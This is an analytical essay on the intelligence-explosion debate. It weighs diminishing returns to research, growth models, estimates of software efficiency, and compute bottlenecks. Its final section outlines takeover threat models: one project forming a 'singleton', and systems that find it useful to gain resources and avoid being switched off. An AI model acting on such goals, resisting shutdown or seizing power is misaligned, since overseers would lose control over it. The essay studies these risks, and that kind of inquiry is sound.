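For the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last. That is far above the twofold limit, so research alone could not make growth accelerate. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but they got harder fast enough to prevent an explosion only in the economy as a whole. The explosion argument therefore depends on how far research productivity falls, and Thorstad's examples show only that it usually does fall.

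Thorstad argues that AI researchers smarter than human ones would still face fishing-out, the depletion of easy discoveries, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Thorstad allows a partial exception, since research productivity falls partly because people have to master an ever larger stock of knowledge, and AI systems are very good at that. This is a fair answer to the idea that AI would make the easy discoveries come back. But Thorstad's claim is about how much improvement a fixed amount of research produces, and AI could greatly increase the amount of research.

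### The dispute over economic growth

A critic made much the same point in the comments on *Summary*, citing Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Explosive growth from AI automation*. That paper asks whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times as fast as today's. In its main model, AI workers can replace human ones, and companies can build more of them just as they build more machines. Output is then:

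Y = A × K^b

A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of capital, which includes both machines and AI workers. The exponent b (which the paper writes as β) determines how much extra output comes from extra capital. If b is 1, twice as many factories and workers produce twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic, and so keeps accelerating, if:

r + b > 1

Here r is the returns to research, as in the earlier growth models. Its value, about 0.32, comes from Bloom and colleagues' work on the US economy. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%. If b is 0.9, doubling capital multiplies output by 1.87. Together, the two effects multiply output by 2.33. An economy that doubles its inputs therefore more than doubles its output, which it can invest in the next round. The threshold for b is 0.68, so growth can accelerate even if ideas quickly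 become harder to find and each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last.

Thorstad replied to the critic that *Against the singularity hypothesis* presents diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, since anyone can offset them by assuming stronger growth. The paper argues that the other side needs to provide a strong argument. Thorstad also objected that the paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that growth can be fast without accelerating. The critic had mentioned China's growth of 10% a year or more in the 2000s, but steady growth of 10% a year is only exponential.

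A second model in *Explosive growth from AI automation* assumes no technological progress. If an AI system that can do one person's work costs $15,000 to build, and society saves at least a fifth of its income, the economy in the model grows by more than 30% a year. That would transform the world within a decade or two, but the growth rate would stay the same.

Both sides are partly right. The critic is right that diminishing returns to research are compatible with accelerating growth. But growth accelerates in this model because the economy builds more AI workers and machines. The later workers don't have to be more intelligent than the first ones, so the model can't show that intelligence would explode. It also can't support an explosion that relies on software research alone with r at 0.32, because then nothing supplies the rest of the required total.

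Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) accepts that AI will speed up science, but predicts that returns to research, r, will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If r fell to zero, b would have to be above 1, but copying every factory and worker gives only b = 1. The post also argues that increasing returns in one industry may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might keep making pizza more cheaply, but people would get tired of pizza and buy hamburgers, and knowing how to make better pizza doesn't necessarily help make hamburgers.

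These are reasons not to treat 0.32 as fixed. But a constant r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so expecting r to fall to zero is an additional assumption, and the post offers little evidence for it. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn that their forecast applies economic models well outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

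### Bottlenecks and physical limits

When only some parts of an algorithm get faster, the other parts limit the speed of the whole. If the parts that took nine-tenths of the running time become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects similar bottlenecks to limit self-improvement. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

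This objection is strong against an explosion that takes hours or days, but weaker against a slower one. Thorstad says in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but the argument shows only that a bottleneck slows it down. A process with a bottleneck can still become ten times as fast. The arithmetic also assumes that the parts of the process stay the same, but a better method may remove the slow part. The limit therefore depends on whether designers can keep finding ways around each bottleneck, and so again on how hard the next step is.

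Physical limits already affect Moore's law. Denser chips need more energy and can overheat, a new factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad infers that every route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles. New resources or methods may get around some of these obstacles, but growth will probably slow while people look for solutions.

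Within any single technology, gains very likely do get harder to find. But this counts against superintelligence only if the obstacles come early. Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates left room for enormous improvements in both software and chips before physical limits. If those estimates are even close, the limits are far off. The problems of silicon transistors may well make the next tenfold improvement expensive, but we can't infer from them how intelligent a machine can be.

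### What more computing power buys

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of how well computers performed five tasks over the years and how much computing power the computers used. On each task, performance improved by roughly the same amount each time computing power was multiplied by a given factor.

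| Task | Typical gain from ten times as much computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasting | Three-day forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to the real molecule |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher |

Chess shows why gains take so much computing power. The number of positions a program must consider multiplies with each move it looks ahead. With ten options per move, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means considering a million. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs came to use about a hundred million times as much computing power, while their ratings rose by only about 38 points a year.

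Thompson and colleagues point out that an input can make up for diminishing returns if it grows exponentially, as computing power did under Moore's law. But they worry about Moore's law breaking down. If each tenfold increase in computing power costs ten times as much, steady progress soon becomes unaffordable. This supports Thorstad's conclusion that exponential growth in intelligence might need resources to grow faster than exponentially.

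How much it supports that conclusion depends partly on the scale, since a gain of 242 Elo points always multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four. Some of the other measures have maximum values that have nothing to do with limits on intelligence. BP's success rate, for example, can't rise by 43 percentage points three times in a row, because it would pass 100%.

The bigger problem is that the study measures the effect of computing power, while the explosion argument is about better designs. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and between 49% and 94% across the five tasks. But software and hardware improved during the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. In chess, better design replaced a great deal of hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention another study that ran a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer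 and found that it would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that in 1996 and 1997.

Thorstad also argues from hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which few people would accept. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can agree that this didn't happen, because a computer's intelligence also depends on the program it runs. The argument is a bigger problem for forecasts that convert computing resources into intelligence. Davidson and colleagues, for example, already allow for very steeply diminishing returns, and expect a trillionfold improvement in software to bring only about four gains as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Four such gains might not amount to superintelligence,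 even though a trillionfold improvement sounds like enough.

Extra computing power can also run more copies of the same model, so the number of AI researchers can grow in proportion to computing power even when their intelligence does not.

### How extraordinary is the claim?

Thorstad's remaining reason concerns the burden of proof. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before we look at the evidence, so that only strong evidence can make it credible. The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion seems extraordinary because of the growth rates involved. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within eighteen months and then becomes infinite.

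The standard is reasonable, but how much evidence it requires depends on the version of the claim. A hundredfold rise in intelligence over a decade or two would satisfy the bounded premise, and it is far more plausible than infinite intelligence in 18 months. At one doubling every two years, a hundredfold rise takes about 13 years. Long periods of growth at that rate are rare, but Thorstad's own transistor figures show that they can happen. Defenders of the explosion still need evidence, beyond the transistor counts themselves, that intelligence can grow as those counts did.

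Falling research productivity can also be counted twice. Someone who finds an explosion implausible because research usually gets harder has already used that fall to lower their starting probability, so it shouldn't lower the probability again as separate evidence.

### A parent that outscores its child

Thorstad's reasons concern how fast intelligence can grow. The theorem behind the 2019 paper on mechanical knowing agents is much more radical, since it implies that an idealised agent working alone can't create one more intelligent than itself. Alexander (2020) gives a more accessible version of the proof in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*.

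The measure starts with computer programs that only print other programs. The program "End" prints nothing and has the value 0. A program that prints "End" has the value 1, and a program that prints that program has the value 2. A program that prints every program in this sequence, one after another forever, has the value ω (omega), the first ordinal after all the counting numbers. A program that prints the ω program has the value ω + 1.

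Alexander calls a program a notation only if everything it prints is also a notation. A notation's value is the smallest ordinal above the values of everything it prints. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above the values of all the programs it knows to be notations. Finding notations with very high values takes mathematical creativity, so Alexander regards the score as a measure of one kind of intelligence.

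Suppose that agent X builds agent Y alone, knows Y's code, and knows that everything Y believes is true. The proof then goes as follows:

- X writes a program, P, that prints every notation Y would list if someone told Y to go on listing them forever.
- X knows that Y makes no mistakes, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation. Therefore X also knows that P is a notation.
- P's value is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score.
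- Since X knows that P is a notation, X's score must be above P's value, and so above Y's score.

X never has to run P, so the proof works even if Y is far too large for X to simulate.

The result depends heavily on what X knows. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that an idealised truthful agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The result therefore applies to parents that know both of these things about their children, even though they can't know both about themselves. AI companies are nowhere near knowing both about their models.

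Alexander also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. On this assumption, someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved. A machine that could prove those theorems a million times as fast would score no higher on Alexander's measure, though it would be extremely useful to a mathematician. Alexander accepts that a child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, and those are the abilities that matter most for designing AI.

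The proof also requires the parent to work alone. If two agents each write half of Y and keep their halves secret, neither knows all of Y's code, so the proof applies to neither. But if a single agent created both of them and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y must still score below that agent. The proof also considers only what the child would list without any outside data, so it doesn't cover what a child might learn from data its parent has never seen. Modern AI systems are built by large teams and learn from enormous amounts of data, so the theorem doesn't limit their successors in practice.

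### Where one algorithm stops improving

For at least one important algorithm, we now know exactly how far it can be improved. AI systems spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, or rectangular grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen tried to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, and found that seven are enough (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices reduces the number of multiplications from about n³ to about n^2.81.

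The search for a lower exponent then looked like a clear example of fishing-out. More than fifty years of increasingly complicated work had brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024, and the last improvement before AI took over changed only the fourth decimal place. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's AI-generated results brought the exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent. The proof shows that a better algorithm could repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than any such network can be.

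The way the exponent approaches 9/4 shows how steps can get harder near a ceiling. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version of the faster method. It gets c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer, and then repeats this many times. The exponent that it can approach depends on c:

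| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |
| No limit | 2.25 |

Even c = 10 beats the old record. After that, each tenfold increase in c lowers the exponent by only about a tenth as much as the last, and the exponent never falls below 2.25.

The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, so it is a poor guide to the work needed at the sizes AI systems use. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constant factors are so large that it would be useless in practice. The November proof includes a lower bound for every size, but the bound is loose. For matrices with 10,000 rows, it is 500 million multiplications, while the school method takes a trillion. Nobody knows how much of that gap a practical algorithm could close. AI could also keep improving after matrix multiplication reached its limit, because a better-designed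 system might need fewer multiplications.

The case also shows the risk of guessing where a ceiling is. The limit turned out to be 9/4, so anyone who inferred from the slow progress near 2.37 that the limit was close to that figure would have been wrong. Many researchers were wrong in the other direction. They expected the limit to be 2, the lowest exponent anyone could hope for, since the answer itself has n² entries. In Maier's account, other mathematicians had shown earlier that OpenAI's method could not go below 9/4, but that left open whether a different method could. A proof about all possible algorithms then showed that none could.

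No comparable proof exists for intelligence. In some fields, people are clearly not near the limit of what is possible. By 2021, the best chess program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached, which means it should score about 98% of the points against that player. Other abilities may reach their limit much sooner. No player, however intelligent, can do better than draw against perfect play at noughts and crosses, and no forecaster can predict next year's weather day by day. A machine could therefore be far better than people at designing algorithms and only slightly better at predicting the weather.

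## What do measurements of AI research show about diminishing returns?

Outside AI, research usually gets harder as a field advances. The explosion argument depends on how much harder AI research gets, which the growth models express as the returns to research, r. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of compute, progress would keep speeding up only if r were above 1. Researchers can already estimate r from records of the progress people have made on the same problems over the years.

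### How to estimate r

Estimating diminishing returns requires data over time on both software efficiency and research effort. Efficiency usually means how little compute a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a language model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year. Research effort is harder to measure, and economists have tried counting authors, staff, spending and experiments.

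The quickest method divides one growth rate by the other. In Jones's model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to L^λ / A^β, where L is research effort and A is efficiency. If efficiency has grown steadily, this fraction has stayed constant, so L^λ and A^β must have grown at the same rate. It follows that:

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers.

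*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that this shortcut can be badly wrong, using data from the open-source chess program Stockfish. The researchers converted Stockfish's gains in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, with about 99 points equal to one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to try out changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55% per year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. But the shortcut is valid only for steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The researchers therefore fitted the full equation, allowing for random shocks and sudden jumps, and got an r of 0.83. The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could still be slightly above 1.

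Steady growth causes a different problem. If research and efficiency both grow exponentially, almost any steadily growing quantity would fit the efficiency data as well as research does. The two series have a correlation of 0.974 for the US economy, the source of the r of 0.32 used in growth models, so 67 years of data are worth only about three for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues got a similar r of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. They could rule this out for Stockfish, though they call even that evidence weaker than they would like.

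### One data point per field

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields in which they had only one overall rate of progress. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. The table adds their result for chess.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
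| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | varied | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, lies entirely above 1. That estimate relies on one of the weakest measurements in the table. Erdil and colleagues inferred the solvers' rate of progress from a published remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

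Staniford complained about extrapolating from less than one data point, and the estimates for the four fields other than chess use only one each. Erdil and colleagues began with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and used the single observation to narrow it. That is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but nobody can check from one observation whether the equation fits. Erdil and colleagues warn that even the wide intervals in the table understate the uncertainty.

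The choice of input matters as much as the statistics. Suppose efficiency in a young field doubles every year. If the staff of its leading laboratories doubles every six months, the shortcut gives an r of 0.5. If the number of people who publish on the subject doubles every two years, it gives an r of 2. Both counts are defensible, but they put the field on opposite sides of the threshold. The Stockfish estimate also differs from the others because it counts tests, which take computing time, instead of people. If the amount of experimentation drives progress, some of the gains attributed to researchers in estimates that count only people may have come from their computers.

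Language models are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than chess or linear programming, but the estimates for them are similarly uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models with a lot of probability above 1 and some below it, and calls the data on inputs and outputs very imperfect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 based on Erdil and colleagues' work and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the parameters behind that figure.

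### Adjusting the estimates for automated research

An r estimated from past research may not apply to a company whose AI systems do all the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to adjust for the differences. It starts from the estimate for computer vision and a much rougher one for algorithms in general. The rougher estimate is an r of about 4, because the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% per year.

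Most of these figures leave out ways of improving a model after its main training, such as better prompts and scaffolds. Forethought thinks that including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. The figures also leave out new abilities. Turning a text predictor into a useful assistant may not save any compute, but it makes the AI a better researcher. Forethought suggests that counting these abilities might double r again, and its best guess for r is about 1 to 4. Both doublings are judgements rather than measurements.

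Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for two reasons. All the historical progress took place while researchers had more and more compute for experiments, but an explosion driven by software alone would have a fixed amount. Researchers may also have made easy discoveries each time they reached a new scale of computing, and these would stop if the scale stopped rising.

Those two ends lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.5, the next three doublings take two, four and eight months, and progress keeps slowing. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half months. Even a value below 1 can bring fast progress for a while. With r at 0.7, the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30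 times as efficient in the first year.

The centre of Forethought's range is about 1, which fits the even odds of acceleration that its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop. Feedback from other fields and the wider economy could make up for a low r in software. In the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, a simulation based on recent AI trends reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work elsewhere.

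#### A newer estimate from AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues use more recent data on the companies that build the most capable models. They count human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research. They combine the three by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. This assumes that companies spend their money well, so that an extra dollar brings the same progress whichever input it buys.

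Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold per year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They assume that training efficiency also tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. They have no data on spending for AI research assistants. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold per year. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, r is now below 1.

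Their efficiency figure is also one of several. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in pretraining, the long first stage of training, was slower for small models than for the largest ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold per year. Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole of AI development is tenfold. The table shows the value of r that each figure implies if research effort triples every year.

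| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | Algorithmic efficiency, estimated from benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

An r above 1 causes acceleration on fixed compute only if AI does all the research. To find out whether progress already feeds on itself while people do part of the work, Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If u is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point, the loop sustains an acceleration when:

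r × u × 6.5 > 1

If r is 1, u must be at least about 15% for AI progress to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that u has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, doubling efficiency makes research about one and a half times as productive, rather than the required two times. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that u has been rising.

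They call this calibration very rough, and the table shows that the result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. If efficiency improves sixfold per year, with everything else unchanged, u has to be only about 9.4%, which is almost exactly the estimate. If it improves tenfold, u has to be about 7%, and AI progress has already passed the threshold.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of compute?

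AI researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it, which takes compute. A company with a million automated researchers and no more chips than before might have far more ideas than it could test. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near zero, because an extra driver is useless without an extra car, while two brands of petrol have a very high one.

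Let K be experimental compute, L research labour and σ (sigma) the elasticity. If both inputs are equally important at the start, the standard formula for research effort is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and automation raises L to 10 while K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, so ten times as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The table gives the result for other elasticities and the most that any number of researchers could achieve. An elasticity of exactly 0 or 1 is a limiting case of the formula.

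| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how this affects an explosion on fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must be above 1. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can accelerate forever only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, r would have to be above 3, and only the central estimates for SAT solvers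 and for algorithms in general have been that high so far.

The threshold at 1 matters less for a limited explosion. With an elasticity of 0.9, research effort can still rise 512-fold before compute stops its growth, which might be enough to reach superintelligence. With an elasticity of 0.5, it can only double.

#### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they could see how strongly the companies shifted from people towards compute.

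The companies shifted a great deal, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. By this estimate, researchers can easily replace compute, and a software explosion is possible if r is high enough. But Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the newest models, rather than a certain amount of raw compute. When they measured compute in experiments of that size, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

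The results disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the newest model takes 100 times as much compute to train. An experiment at the scale of that model then costs ten times as much as before. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If we use the price of compute, they spent a larger share on something that was getting cheaper, so they were using it to replace other things. If we use the price of a large experiment, the same spending went to something that was getting more expensive, which they evidently couldn't do without.

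More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because each estimate already looks fairly precise and the disagreement is about what researchers need. The data on research compute, which matter most, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they say that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

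Whitfill and Wu point out, in favour of the estimate near zero, that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the newest models shouldn't have changed the result. The higher estimate, however, is based on better data. The 2026 papers haven't resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of the model.

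#### Ways around the bottleneck

Forethought expects automated researchers to find ways to work within a fixed amount of compute. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on scaffolds and prompts, which take little compute to test. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm let a laptop train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

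This last argument works only if GPT-3-sized experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve the efficiency of experiments and of the newest models by the same proportion. If companies use the savings to train stronger models, as they usually have, and researchers need to test ideas at that level, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

Small experiments could still replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A company that can always extrapolate this far can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but it gets that gain only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate speeds up progress without changing the condition for an explosion. The bottleneck goes away only if AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments,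 so that each generation needs less compute per idea than the last. That is another premise about smarter designers, and nobody has measured whether it holds.

### What has driven recent progress?

If AI had improved mainly because companies trained models with more compute, automating research would make little difference. Training compute grew about four- to fivefold per year from 2010. If Ho and colleagues are right that efficiency grew sixfold per year, software contributed slightly more than half of the combined growth, measured in doublings.

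Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives software an even larger role in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

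Outsiders estimate software progress by taking the growth in capability and subtracting the part due to compute. If they overestimate how much compute a model used, they underestimate software progress, and their estimate of r is too low. Kaplan's figures are therefore a reason to prefer the lower rows of the efficiency table, at least for Anthropic.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because a company can use modest amounts of compute for each final training run and enormous amounts for experiments to discover how to train the model. Better algorithms can be the main source of progress even if researchers find them mostly by running more experiments. So we can't infer that extra researchers with the same chips would have found those algorithms sooner just because the algorithms were important.

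Suppose that efficiency grows sixfold in a year while researchers and experimental compute both triple. The ratio of growth rates gives an r of 1.6. If labour and compute each contribute half of research effort and the elasticity is 1, extra labour alone has returns of 0.8. The same year of progress is therefore compatible with an explosion if compute keeps growing along with AI labour, and with a slowdown if it doesn't.

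### More code, few more releases

In ordinary software development, a large gain at one stage can produce a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match either. If we treat coding as one of several steps done in sequence, and the 180% as an increase in coding speed, we would expect a 30% gain in releases if coding had originally taken a little over a third of the total time. The rest would have gone to steps that AI didn't speed up, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works.

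The analogy is imperfect because ordinary developers may release little extra software simply because few people want it, whereas an AI company has every reason to use a better algorithm as soon as it finds one. The study also covers tools that help people, while the growth models assume systems that replace them. But something similar seems to happen inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the company's staff estimated their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at roughly fourfold.

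The bottlenecks Thorstad described can also occur within AI software, if AI improves only some parts of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts that are easy to test, then stalls once the other parts become the bottleneck. Someone who measured r during a spurt could find a value well above 1 shortly before r fell.

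### How far can numbers replace a law?

People who know this evidence well still disagree about what will happen. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof without training a model, so if experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI could improve itself.

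Ege Erdil, who helped produce the estimates for chess and computer vision, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. His forecast is compatible with central estimates of r above 1, because r describes how progress would go once AI does the research, while his forecast also depends on when AI will start doing it.

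Staniford asked for evidence of a general law, but the bounded premise requires only that progress keeps up over a limited range. Researchers have measured such a range for software efficiency. Computer vision algorithms became about 10,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2022, and the central estimate of r for that period is above 1. Ord is right that such measurements can't show what happens beyond the range they cover, but a hundredfold improvement would be well within the range measured here.

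But the measurements can't yet replace the premise. They describe efficiency rather than intelligence, they come from a period when compute was growing fast, and most of the margins of error include values above and below 1. The dependence on compute would be the easiest of these problems to study. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the teams' progress. To save money, the companies could use AI agents as the extra labour, or ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

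## Does the case for catastrophic risk depend on the premise?

If design capacity doesn't rise fast enough with intelligence, AI may still match people at most kinds of work, but it won't quickly far surpass them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the belief that AI threatens human survival. The best-known argument for the danger does depend on an explosion, but several others don't.

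### Arguments that need an explosion

Thorstad divides the best-known argument for catastrophic risk, which comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, into three claims. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one terrible for us. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

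Only the singularity hypothesis depends on how design capacity rises, and it explains how a single system could get far enough ahead to act on its goals. Bostrom thinks the rise to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years. He argues that on that timescale one project is likely to gain a decisive advantage and form a "singleton", a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world.

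How far ahead one project gets depends on how long it takes to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, compared with the gap between projects. Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If the transition takes three months, the first project will finish before the second starts. If it takes five years, the first will be only a tenth of the way through when the second starts, and more projects may join in before it finishes.

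Ord adds that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If each new model is 20% more capable than the last, the first to cause serious trouble will probably be only slightly more dangerous than models people have already handled, but if each is a hundred times more capable, the first serious accident could be one that society never recovers from.

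*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records some sceptics' argument that without a fast takeoff (a rapid rise past the human level), society will have time to observe, debate and respond to early signs. But even without an intelligence explosion, progress could still be too fast for that.

### What doubt about the explosion should change

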